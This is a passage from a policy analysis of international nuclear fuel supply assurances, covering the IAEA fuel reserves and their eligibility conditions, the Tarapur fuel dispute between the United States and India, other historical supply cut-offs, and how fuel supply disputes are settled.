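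The other reason was the purpose of the reserves. Earlier in 2009 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly African, Asian and Latin American states, had rejected "any attempts aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities" because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". Harvey (2010), in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, quotes the statement and concedes that these states had understood the promoters correctly. The promoters wanted as few national enrichment plants as possible, and hoped to lure countries away from them because an outright ban was unachievable. Removing the formal condition therefore could not satisfy a government that objected to this aim.

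Few of the eight opponents were likely customers. Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela had no power reactors, and Pakistan could not have qualified because it does not accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan appear on Rauf's 2015 list of countries with small enrichment plants. Most of the "no" votes thus came from states defending a right they used or might want later. The votes are weak evidence of how a country that buys all its fuel would have valued the offer.

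In December 2010 the Board approved the LEU Bank with 28 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions. The country-by-country table in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight opponents of 2009 voted yes. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. Two new members, Ecuador and Tunisia, also abstained.

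A European diplomat told Horner that the changed membership had helped, and that the United States had lobbied hard and learned from the first vote. Some governments had complained in 2009 that they had too little time to consider the Russian proposal. The later text also stated more explicitly that a country could receive LEU and still keep the right to build or expand its own fuel plants. This wording probably made it easier to abstain, but it did not win over any of the earlier opponents.

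India moved from abstention to support, although it cannot use the bank. It has never joined the treaty and keeps some of its reactors outside safeguards. It explained that it wanted to take part in such schemes as a supplier.

### The conditions that survived

The Angarsk reserve and the LEU Bank impose nearly the same conditions. A country must meet some before it receives fuel and promise to observe the others afterwards.

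| Condition | What it establishes | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | Inspectors have a legal right to check all the state's peaceful nuclear material | IAEA Director General, from the agency's own records |
| Finding of no diversion | The material that the state declared is still accounted for | IAEA Secretariat, in its annual safeguards report |
| No open safeguards issue | The Board is not considering a complaint about the state | Board of Governors, through its agenda and decisions |
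| Peaceful use only | The state will keep the supplied LEU, and plutonium made from it, out of weapons and military work | IAEA inspectors, after delivery |
| No further enrichment, reprocessing or re-export without IAEA agreement | The supplied material will stay in a form and place that the agency knows about | IAEA, case by case |

Whether a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement is a yes-or-no question. The safeguards condition became stricter during the bargaining. The draft rules for the LEU Bank in May 2009 required safeguards only on the LEU supplied, which would have admitted nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rules that the Board approved in 2010 require safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities. This added no new obligation for non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, because Article III already requires them to conclude a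 comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The finding of no diversion comes from bookkeeping and inspection. A state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors examine the records, count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the reports. The Secretariat then draws a conclusion for each state once a year. A country that applies in April therefore relies on a judgement about its conduct in an earlier year.

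The Board's part is more political. If country A from the earlier example has cut off country B and sits on the Board, it may try to have the Board take up an accusation against B, which would make B ineligible while the matter was open. The IAEA Statute lets the Board settle most questions by simple majority, so other members could dismiss a baseless charge, but B would need a majority on its side just when a powerful supplier had turned against it. This criterion therefore gives a hostile supplier some influence over releases, even though the Board does not vote on them.

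The last two conditions apply to the supplied uranium, not to the country's whole nuclear programme. B may not further enrich LEU from the bank unless the IAEA agrees, but it may still build an enrichment plant and feed it with other uranium. Buyers were used to such restrictions, since American law has long required them in nuclear cooperation agreements. The Board's members could thus accept a ban on enriching the supplied fuel, while many of them refused to promise not to enrich at all.

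It is unclear how firmly receiving states accept these terms. Neither reserve has a known customer yet, so the evidence is limited to Board votes by governments that mostly expected never to apply for fuel.

### What a finding of no diversion misses

In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that the safeguards criteria were too weak because they covered only declared material. If inspectors found a hidden stock of uranium and the state then placed it under safeguards, the stock would count as declared. As long as nobody diverted it, the annual report could truthfully record no diversion, even though inspectors might still not know where the uranium came from or whether there was more.

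The condition about open issues might not exclude such a state either. In the draft that Goldschmidt read, a state failed the condition only if the Board was considering a specific report about it, and the Secretariat might mention the discovery only in its annual report. The final wording is somewhat broader and covers any safeguards issue before the Board, but somebody still has to bring the issue to the Board.

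Iran's case shows how much this leaves to the Board. In 2009 the IAEA continued to confirm that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but there was concern about things Iran had not declared in time, such as an enrichment plant near Qom. The IAEA (2009) announced that the Board passed a resolution about Iran's safeguards on the day it approved the Angarsk reserve. Iran was ineligible for the reserve because its case was before the Board. When the Board considered the British scheme in 2011, Iran's ambassador called the scheme's similar criteria "discriminative", according to Seed Daily, a news site.

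Goldschmidt proposed that the Secretariat at least confirm that it had no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country. He thought it would be better to require an Additional Protocol. Under this agreement, a state must tell the IAEA about activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors may visit undeclared locations at short notice. Without a protocol, the agency cannot normally conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

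Russia seems to have considered something close to this. A Russian paper of May 2009 would have required the IAEA to conclude that all nuclear material in the country "had been accounted for". Goldschmidt took this to imply an Additional Protocol. Two weeks later, the Director General's report to the Board omitted the condition, and Goldschmidt asked whether Russia had changed its mind. The agreement signed in 2010 refers only to declared material.

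The main argument against requiring a protocol is that the treaty does not oblige any state to sign one. The requirement would have made a new obligation a condition of access to fuel, as would requiring states to give up enrichment. Leaving out the protocol requirement did not win over Argentina, Brazil or Egypt, which had not signed protocols by 2009 and voted against the reserve. It may have kept other developing countries from voting against the reserve too.

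Harvey's account suggests that requiring a protocol would have made little practical difference. Nearly all eligible countries that were building nuclear power plants already had one in force, so the requirement would have excluded few likely customers and given inspectors little new information. It would have mattered for the rare applicant with something to hide, the case Goldschmidt had in mind.

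### When a supplier may stop

The reserves are used only after ordinary supply has failed. National law and agreements between governments determine whether a supplier may lawfully stop deliveries.

American law has the longest list of reasons for stopping supply. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state if the President determines that, since March 1978, it has exploded a nuclear device, ended its IAEA safeguards or materially violated them. Exports must also end if the state has done work of "direct significance" for making a bomb, unless the President sees enough progress towards stopping it. Exports to any country must end if it materially violates its cooperation agreement with the United States or helps another state towards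 a weapon.

The President can waive the cut-off by determining that it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence. The waiver takes effect unless Congress opposes it within 60 days of continuous session. An outsider could check whether most of the triggers have occurred, but the President decides whether they have and whether they should matter. A customer can't appeal to anyone outside the American government.

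### India bargains over the ending

The United States cut off fuel for India's Tarapur reactors after India's 1974 nuclear test. India therefore sought protection against another cut-off when the two governments negotiated a new agreement, which they completed in July 2007 and brought into force in December 2008.

Under Article 5 of the agreement, the United States undertook to support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against disruption over the lifetime of the country's reactors. If supply failed anyway, the two governments would convene a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it. Article 14 requires a year's written notice of termination, with reasons, and prompt consultations. The two sides must also consider whether the conduct in question was a response to a changed security environment or to similar actions by other states. This wording could cover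 an Indian nuclear test that followed a Pakistani or Chinese one.

The one-year notice period protects India less than it seems to, because a party that wants to terminate may stop cooperating as soon as it determines that consultations cannot settle the matter. The United States could therefore halt deliveries well before the year ended, although it would first have to give its reasons and hear India's reply.

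Congress weakened the fuel assurances further. When it approved the agreement in October 2008, it declared that if American exports to India ended under US law, the United States would try to prevent other countries from supplying India. It also declared that any fuel reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". The agreement and the law are compatible if the United States helps India after an accidental disruption and obstructs it after a nuclear test. But the Congressional Research Service suggests that India may have wanted the reserve specifically to withstand a cutoff after a test.

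A similar argument took place in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had to exempt India from its rule against selling to countries without full safeguards. Several members wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested a weapon. The final text of September 2008 instead provides for consultations. The group would need a consensus to cut India off, so one friendly supplier could prevent it. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", but this was only its own view.

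The preamble to India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA also allows India to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops. The head of India's atomic energy commission called them "unspecified sovereign actions". ElBaradei maintained that the agreement's specific termination clauses took precedence over such general language. In 2009 India obtained a stronger promise from Russia, which agreed to keep supplying fuel even if their cooperation agreement ended. India could ask for such terms because it offered a large market. It had told the United States that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of reactor capacity from American companies.

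### Why the Emirates said yes

In its agreement with the United States, signed in May 2009 and in force from that December, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, a condition that many other states had refused. If it breaks this promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied.

The order of events helps explain this. The Emirates had already announced in an April 2008 policy paper that it would forgo domestic enrichment and reprocessing, so the treaty gave legal force to a policy the government could present as its own. Nunn had used the same idea when he spoke of a "sovereign choice". The Emirates also gave up little economically. According to the Congressional Research Service, an enrichment plant serving only a few reactors would probably not be viable, since one large plant can supply up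 to a quarter of the world market.

The Emirates also got much more than a claim on an emergency stock. It gained access to American nuclear technology for a programme it was just beginning, and its renunciation reassured other governments about a new programme in the Gulf.

In an agreed minute to the treaty, the United States promised that the Emirates' terms would be no less favourable than those it gave to any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If one of those states gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for consultations on amending its own. The Emirates thus shared the Group of 77's concern about discrimination, but dealt with it in a bilateral agreement. The promise bound no other country, which may also have mattered. In December 2010 the Emirates co-sponsored the resolution on the LEU Bank, whose rules disclaim any such condition.

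It is hard to say which of these reasons was decisive. The Emirates still accepted a condition for cooperation, like the one in the American offer of 2005. But they had chosen the policy first, got reactors in return, and could reopen the bargain if other states got better terms.

### Who decides that supply should stop

The events that can end or block supply fall into three groups, according to who decides that they have happened.

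| Decision | Events | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Technical finding by the IAEA | Safeguards agreement no longer in force; Secretariat cannot conclude that there was no diversion | Angarsk reserve, LEU Bank, British assurance |
| Decision by a political body | IAEA Board takes up a safeguards issue; Nuclear Suppliers Group agrees to stop trade; UN Security Council imposes sanctions | Both IAEA-controlled reserves and the British assurance; exports by the group's members; all UN members |
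| Supplier's discretion | President determines that a customer has tested a weapon or broken an agreement; government changes its export standards; supplier gives notice | US law and bilateral agreements; British assurance; Angarsk reserve |

Schemes can classify the same event differently. Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion, but the cut-off depends on a presidential determination under American law and on a consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Inspectors could photograph an enrichment plant in the Emirates, but the United States would still decide whether to end cooperation.

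Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance combines all three. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains the model agreement, which requires Britain to suspend the export licence for as long as the Director General cannot confirm that the customer country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has comprehensive safeguards and a finding of no diversion, and has no safeguards issue before the Board.

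Otherwise Britain may revoke or suspend the licence only if its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it. But the model agreement does not fix the standards as they stood at signature, so a later government could change them. Each agreement also lasts for at most three years, after which Britain can decline to sign another. The standards cover human rights and regional stability as well as proliferation, so a customer with a perfect safeguards record could still lose its fuel.

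## Case histories of interrupted fuel supply

In 1978 the US Congress set new conditions for nuclear exports and applied them to fuel that the United States had promised India in 1963. The dispute lasted until the promise expired in 1993, and the case is the most fully documented fuel cut-off. American allies also had supply shocks in 1974 and 1977, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted a fuel trade that had run for decades.

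### The promise to Tarapur

The Tarapur power station, on the coast north of Bombay, runs on enriched uranium, which India did not produce. In an August 1963 agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), the United States committed to sell India all the fuel the station needed for thirty years. In return, India promised to run the station only on American uranium and on plutonium made from it.

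Other clauses limited what India could do with the fuel. It could reprocess spent fuel in its own plants only if both governments determined that safeguards would work there. It could hold no more uranium than one full load plus whatever the two sides thought the station needed to run continuously, so it could not stockpile fuel for a long dispute. If India broke its safeguards guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could suspend the agreement and demand its uranium back. The same article gave India no matching right if fuel deliveries stopped.

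On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, both under separate agreements. India's 1963 guarantees covered only what the United States supplied for Tarapur. Four years after the test, President Jimmy Carter told Congress he still had "the highest confidence" that India would honour them (*Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, American Presidency Project).

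### A new law for an old contract

Deliveries slowed after 1975, when the United States changed its licensing procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, now had to approve each export. In March 1978 India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, told parliament that 7.6 tonnes due the previous September had still not left the United States. Three American environmental groups had asked for public hearings, and the commission had put off its decision because two members were absent. The Tarapur plant used 17 to 21 tonnes a year and was already producing less electricity. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978), a record of India's lower house, shows that Desai nevertheless refused to call the delay a breach. He said the United States had to follow its own procedures, just as India did.

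That month the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law. It barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, which the 1963 agreement had not required. The Act exempted licence applications made before 10 September 1979 for shipments planned to begin before 10 March 1980. India would not open its other nuclear plants to inspectors. Desai had already told parliament that he would rather close Tarapur than sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get fuel.

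In April 1978 the commission split two to two on whether to export the delayed 7.6 tonnes. Carter used a power in the new act to authorise the export himself. He argued that a refusal would undermine efforts to persuade India to accept full safeguards, and that Congress had created the grace period to allow time for those efforts.

Persuasion failed, and India's next two applications, of September 1978 and August 1979, led to a dispute over whether the grace period covered them. The State Department thought it covered both. The commission disagreed and voted unanimously in May 1980 against granting the licences. Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, warned him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the vote would make it harder to win over Congress.

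In June 1980 Carter overruled the commission again and authorised 39,718 kilograms of fuel, about two years' supply. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, maintained that the applications fell within the grace period, so his decision set no precedent for exempting anyone from the law. He added that supplying the fuel would keep American controls in place at Tarapur and strengthen ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

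Congress could still block the export if both houses voted against it. The House of Representatives did so on 18 September by 298 votes to 98, but six days later the Senate allowed the shipment by 48 votes to 46, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Carter had telephoned several wavering senators, and his secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, had made written promises. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1980) summarises them: the administration would hold back the second half of the fuel until Tarapur needed it, consult Congress before releasing it, and cancel it if India tested another nuclear device.

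India received the first half but not the second. Its next licence application, made in September 1980, was still undecided in April 1981, when American officials told an Indian delegation that US law left no hope of further supplies and suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that some delays had been "so inordinate that they almost amount to default", according to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981).

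### The argument over breach

India argued that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963. Rao said the agreement had the force of a treaty because both governments had completed their constitutional procedures for it. If the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer have to keep the promises it had made in return. Desai had said in 1978 that India could then buy fuel elsewhere and reprocess what it had already used. "Then we will not be bound by any restrictions", he said. This worried Washington because Tarapur's spent fuel contained plutonium.

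The agreement's wording gives some support to India's first point. Article II says that the United States "will sell" Tarapur's fuel, and makes no exception for later changes in American law. Article V subjects exports to American laws and licence requirements, but it covers equipment and services and expressly excludes nuclear fuel. But Article II left the detailed terms of sale to a separate contract, which could carry its own conditions.

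General treaty law also favours India. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, and lets one side suspend or end a treaty if the other materially breaches it. Neither country has joined the convention, but much of it restates customary international law.

American officials took the threat seriously without accepting India's argument. In June 1980 Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told a House committee that if Congress blocked the shipments, India was "very likely to consider itself free of its obligations" and might reprocess the American fuel. Carter cited the same risk as a reason for shipping. The administration's generous reading of the grace period was useful because it postponed the question of whether the United States had broken its promise.

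The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a private group, gave a fuller reply in *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief for the American side. The brief argued that India's duties would continue after 1993, while India maintained that from then on it could use Tarapur's plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. The brief treated India's position as a repudiation of the agreement, and therefore as a breach already under way. On this view, the United States could lawfully get France, which by then was supplying the fuel in its place, to withhold deliveries until India gave assurances.

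The brief urged the government to act soon, because by 1993 the government would have no deliveries left to withhold. Any guarantee with an end date gives a supplier that distrusts its customer the same reason to stop early, since the supplier loses leverage as the date approaches.

India's position was weaker in practice than on paper, because it still needed the fuel. In 1981 a member of parliament asked whether the government would take the United States to the International Court of Justice. Rao replied that the government had no interest in going to court and only wanted a decision either way. A year later he said India had never wanted to end the agreement unilaterally, because parts of it worked in India's favour. Piloo Mody, an opposition member, thought India could get such fuel almost nowhere else under the 1963 terms. The right to reprocess was probably more useful to India as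 a threat than it would have been if India had used it.

### France as substitute

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the fuel deliveries to India. The 1963 agreement would otherwise stay the same, as would the 1971 agreement that put the IAEA in charge of inspections. France had no law like the American one, so India would get its fuel without accepting new conditions. The United States would keep India's safeguards commitments in place without breaking its own law.

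The plan nearly failed over the question of what would happen after 1993. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), the record of an October debate in India's upper house, France did not object to India reprocessing the fuel but wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement ended. Rao refused, as he had when the Americans asked for the same thing. One member said the station was running at only 40 to 50 per cent of its capacity. India and the United States amended their agreement on 30 November through an exchange of notes, published in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America*.

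This arrangement is the closest historical example of the substitute suppliers that the IAEA proposed in 2007 as the second layer of assurance. It depended on unusual circumstances, because the government that had stopped deliveries chose its own replacement to keep India bound by the old agreement. A supplier that wanted to punish India would have had no reason to ask France to take over.

The agreement expired in October 1993, and France stopped supplying fuel. By then France had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and required safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, as the United States had done since 1978. India turned to China, which supplied fuel from 1995, and later to Russia. In 1994 India made a new agreement with the IAEA to keep Tarapur's nuclear material under safeguards, so it did not in practice claim the freedom the Wisconsin Project had feared.

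### Shocks to Europe and Japan

In July 1974, two months after India's nuclear test, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes this as a commercial decision to give up less lucrative business, although the timing suggests a response to India. The halt hit West European countries and Japan hard because they depended on American enriched uranium for their reactors.

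The halt applied to new contracts, so it was not a cut-off in the usual sense. It disrupted planning, since a utility will not order a reactor without knowing where its fuel will come from. Allied governments began to doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier. Sarkar says this gave France and West Germany another reason to develop the full range of fuel technologies themselves and sell them abroad. West Germany, for example, tried to sell Brazil a jet-nozzle method of enriching uranium. The American decision thus encouraged the spread of enrichment technology, even though no dispute over weapons was involved.

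Canada interrupted its uranium exports over concern about nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test, it announced stricter safeguards conditions in December 1974, including a right of consent over the reprocessing of its uranium, and asked existing customers to accept them. The European Community and Japan had not done so by the end of 1976, and in January 1977 Canada stopped shipping uranium to them. Deliveries resumed about a year later, after both had accepted tighter terms. Neither had broken its contract. Canada had decided that the existing conditions were no longer sufficient because of something another country had done.

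The American law of 1978 also affected Europe, but less severely. One of its export conditions clashed with the agreement between the United States and Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation. Carter waived the condition for another twelve months from 10 March 1980, the day India's grace period ended. He told congressional leaders that continued cooperation was essential to show that the United States was a reliable partner. He had similar reasons for shipping fuel to Tarapur, but the cases differed because India had tested a nuclear device and kept some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors. The law gave the President the same discretion in both cases, but Europe had more support in Congress.

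### The American ban on Russian uranium

In May 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in response to the war in Ukraine, effective that August. The Energy Department may waive the ban, within annual limits, for buyers with no workable alternative or when the imports serve the national interest. All waivers expire at the end of 2027. In November 2024 Russia retaliated by restricting exports of enriched uranium to the United States, though its officials could still license individual shipments.

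Neither measure has stopped the trade. American reactor operators bought about 3.28 million SWU of Russian enrichment in 2025, almost 26 per cent of their total purchases, up from 17 per cent a decade earlier. These figures come from official data reported by Bloomberg and reproduced in nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said that "despite all bans, the Americans buy it" because the price made sense for them, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia 'ready to keep supplying enriched uranium to USA'*.

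A kilogram of 5 per cent reactor fuel takes 7.29 SWU to produce, so American purchases from Russia in 2025 correspond to about 450 tonnes of fuel. The American Assured Fuel Supply held about 230 tonnes when it opened, enough to replace those purchases for half a year. The United States has the largest national fuel reserve of the schemes described earlier, but it still needed more than three years of waivers to stop buying from one supplier. The waivers give enrichment companies time to expand.

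### States with Russian-designed reactors

Russian-designed reactors need fuel assemblies of a particular shape, and for a long time Rosatom's subsidiaries were the usual source. Five EU states run such reactors. Murphy (2024), in *Western, Russian nuclear industries still intertwined, report says*, reported for Reuters that by September 2024 some of these states had looked for other fuel and several had stockpiled Russian fuel. Stockpiling was a sensible precaution because fresh assemblies can be stored for years, but in the short run it raised payments to the supplier these states wanted to leave.

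The EU paid more than $700 million for Russian uranium products in 2024, mostly enriched uranium and finished assemblies, according to *Ending European Union imports of Russian uranium* by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Bruegel considers the strategic risk of depending on Russia more important than the money, which was small beside the $18 billion Rosatom earned abroad that year. Hungary chose to add a supplier while keeping its Russian one. In November 2025 it signed agreements with the United States that covered fuel for its existing Paks plant and relief from American sanctions on the plant's Russian-built extension, according to the environmental group Bellona (2026).

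Ukraine made the most complete break from Russian fuel. Before the 2022 invasion, its 15 reactors produced about half of its electricity, and it bought most of their fuel from Russia. It ended those purchases that year. In June 2022 Westinghouse agreed to supply fuel for the whole fleet, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Ukraine*. Westinghouse's Swedish branch makes the assemblies and Urenco supplies the enriched uranium, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Urenco signs long-term fuel deal with Energoatom* (2023). Ukraine could switch quickly because it had tested and used Westinghouse assemblies for years before the invasion.

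Ukraine then needed help paying for enriched uranium. In 2024 Energoatom, the state company that runs the reactors, borrowed €181 million from Deutsche Bank and Barclays with a British government guarantee, according to World Nuclear News' *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine*. In June 2026 Britain added a £210 million guarantee for two more years of Urenco uranium, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *United Kingdom Provides GBP 210 Million Guarantee* (2026). Urenco's contract runs to 2035. The reserves, by contrast, offer uranium but no credit.

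### Ukraine's share in Angarsk

Ukraine had also held a share in a scheme meant to make Russian supply dependable. In October 2010 its state concern Nuclear Fuel became the registered owner of 10 per cent of the international enrichment centre at Angarsk. It paid 2.6 million rubles, then worth less than $100,000, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). The enrichment that came with the stake would have met perhaps a thirtieth of Ukraine's needs.

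The members later renewed the founding agreement for another ten years. The centre's director, Gleb Yefremov, then expected to sign a three-year contract for Ukrainian uranium, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine plan to sign new contract on uranium supplies*. BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana* reports that Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre on 5 February 2023, which run until 2073. It is unclear what became of the shares.

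Ukraine owned a share of the company but did not control the plant, which stood on Russian territory and operated under Russian law. Joint ownership may protect a customer from being refused supply for commercial reasons, but it could not make the enrichment usable once Russia had invaded Ukraine.

### Seven interruptions and their causes

| Interruption | Who stopped the trade | Immediate cause | Notice | What the customer did |
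|---|---|---|---|---|
| New American enrichment contracts, 1974 | Supplier | Commercial decision | Little or none | Europe developed its own fuel technology |
| Canadian uranium for Europe and Japan, 1977 | Supplier | Stricter safeguards policy | About two years | Accepted tighter terms |
| American fuel for Tarapur, 1980–82 | Supplier | New export law | Up to two years | Accepted France as substitute |
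| French fuel for Tarapur, 1993 | Supplier | Expiry, with stricter export policy | Date known in advance | Bought from China, then Russia |
| Russian fuel for Ukraine, 2022 | Customer | Invasion by the supplier | None | Bought from Westinghouse and Urenco |
| Russian uranium for the United States, from 2024 | Customer | New import law | Waivers to the end of 2027 | Kept buying under waivers |
| Russian restriction on the same trade, 2024 | Supplier | Retaliation for the American ban | Little or none | Bought under individual licences |

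Five of the seven interruptions followed a change of law or policy in the supplier state. The count is four if the French case is excluded, since France delivered until the agreed date. In the other two, the customer stopped buying. None of the seven followed an established breach of the supply agreement by the customer.

Tarapur is the hardest case to classify. India's test broke no guarantee in the Tarapur agreement, and the United States was still shipping fuel, slowly, six years later. But the test prompted the American law, so a defender of the cut-off can say that India's conduct caused it. The closest case to a supplier punishing a breach is Canada's decision to end nuclear cooperation with India after 1974. Canada thought India had misused a research reactor it had supplied, and India replied that a peaceful explosion was not a military use. The table omits this case because Canada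 withheld mainly reactor technology.

A fuel reserve under today's rules would have helped in few of these cases, if any. The LEU Bank's 90 tonnes would have fuelled Tarapur for more than four years, longer than the gap between the last American delivery and the French arrangement. But India could not have drawn on it, because the bank has the same safeguards requirement that led to the cut-off. The United States is also ineligible because it is a nuclear-weapon state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In 1974 existing customers still received their fuel, and in 1977 Canada's customers would have had to show that they could not buy LEU elsewhere.

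Ukraine comes closest to the customer the reserves were designed for, because it had a clean safeguards record and lost its main supplier for political reasons. But Urenco was willing to sell to it, so Ukraine would have failed the LEU Bank's market test. Its immediate need was for fuel assemblies that fitted its reactors, and the reserves contain only uranium hexafluoride. It could also hardly have collected fuel from Russia's Angarsk reserve during the war.

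Seven chosen cases cannot show how often supply fails. A decade of uneventful deliveries leaves almost no diplomatic record, whereas Tarapur was debated at length in legislatures on two continents. The cases also cannot show how many customers kept to their terms because they feared a cut-off, since a successful threat produces no interruption to count. No customer breached its terms in any of the seven cases, but this is weak evidence that misuse is rare. It is better evidence that suppliers have often changed the terms for customers who had kept to them.

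The selection also favours disputes between governments over disputes between companies and their shareholders. Iran's long dispute with Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company in which it held a stake, does not fit the table because the two sides disagreed about who had broken the contract.

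## How fuel supply disputes were judged

The fuel schemes rarely name anyone to decide whether a supplier may stop deliveries. Most agreements between governments leave the question to those governments. Commercial fuel contracts usually provide for arbitration, in which the two sides choose a panel and accept its ruling. Iran's dispute with the French enrichment company Eurodif went through arbitration and the French courts between 1979 and 1991. More recently, a tribunal has ruled on uranium that Niger withheld from the French company Orano.

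### Agreements without a judge

Russia and the IAEA agreed to settle any dispute about the Angarsk reserve "by consultations between them", and their agreement provides no further step if consultations fail. The founding agreement of the separate enrichment centre at Angarsk (reprinted in Yudin) leaves disputes to negotiation between the governments. Russia and Kazakhstan appoint equal numbers of members to a Joint Consultative Commission, which considers disagreements about the agreement, including its non-proliferation requirements. But the commission can only make recommendations, and these need a unanimous vote, so Russia's members can block any recommendation against Russia. The IAEA may send an adviser, and by February 2011 it had done so once, for a meeting about admitting Armenian and Ukrainian shareholders.

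A state that buys shares in the centre also gets a shareholder's rights under Russian law. Those rights might help in a dispute with the centre's managers over dividends, but the Russian government controls the export licence.

Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance also relies on consultation or negotiation to settle disputes, unless all the parties agree to another procedure. But under the IAEA's published model agreement, either government may ask the Director General at any time to confirm that the customer country still meets the safeguards conditions. The Director General does not judge whether Britain has applied its export standards fairly, which is the issue a customer with a clean record would be most likely to dispute.

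The British agreement also treats the two sides differently when it expires, after at most three years. Britain's promise not to interrupt supply ends, but the customer's promises about how it will use the LEU continue, as does Britain's right to demand the uranium back if the customer breaks them. It makes sense for the customer's promises to continue, since LEU can last longer than three years and its misuse would still matter. But after expiry Britain has almost no obligations left to breach.

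The host agreement for the LEU Bank is the only one of the scheme agreements that requires an outside decision when negotiations fail. Three arbitrators make that decision, and it is final. Under the text Kazakhstan ratified, the IAEA's Director General chooses one, Kazakhstan chooses another, and those two choose the chair. If either side has not named its arbitrator within six months of the other, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chair within a further six months, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the choice. One side could therefore delay the start of arguments by about a year. Only Kazakhstan and the IAEA can bring a case, so Country B from the earlier example, waiting for a train from the Ulba plant, would have to rely on the IAEA to bring one.

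B would have its own supply agreement with the IAEA. The Statute, the agency's founding treaty, requires the IAEA's project agreements to "make appropriate provision regarding settlement of disputes" but does not specify the form. Such a provision could settle a disagreement between B and the IAEA over, for example, the quality of the uranium. It would not bind country A, whose supply cut-off had led B to turn to the bank, because A would not have signed the agreement.

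Article XVII of the IAEA Statute sends disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, unless the parties settle them by negotiation or agree on another method. A broken fuel contract does not usually raise a question about the Statute. The nearest connection is Article IX, which requires a member to deliver "without delay" any material it has made available to the IAEA when the agency requests it. Another state might argue that this covers the Angarsk reserve. Russia could reply that it and the IAEA had already agreed on another method, consultations.

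### What the Board can order

The Board of Governors can rule against a state, but its powers under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute apply to recipients. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it at once and informs all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may order the agency or a member state to reduce or suspend assistance, and may call for the return of material and equipment.

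This procedure gives an accused state notice, a hearing of sorts and time to correct the problem, which is more than most customers get from a supplier government acting alone. A state whose fuel supply was cut off without cause can ask the Board for support or for a release from a reserve, but the Board cannot order the supplier to resume deliveries or rule that it must honour its contract.

The Statute also does not define non-compliance, so each case depends on what a majority of the Board is willing to call non-compliance (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023). Governments on the Board judge the evidence knowing who the accused state's allies are. The lack of a definition lets the Board overlook a bookkeeping error, but it also means a customer cannot tell from the text alone which conduct would end its supply.

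### Can the Director General judge a contract?

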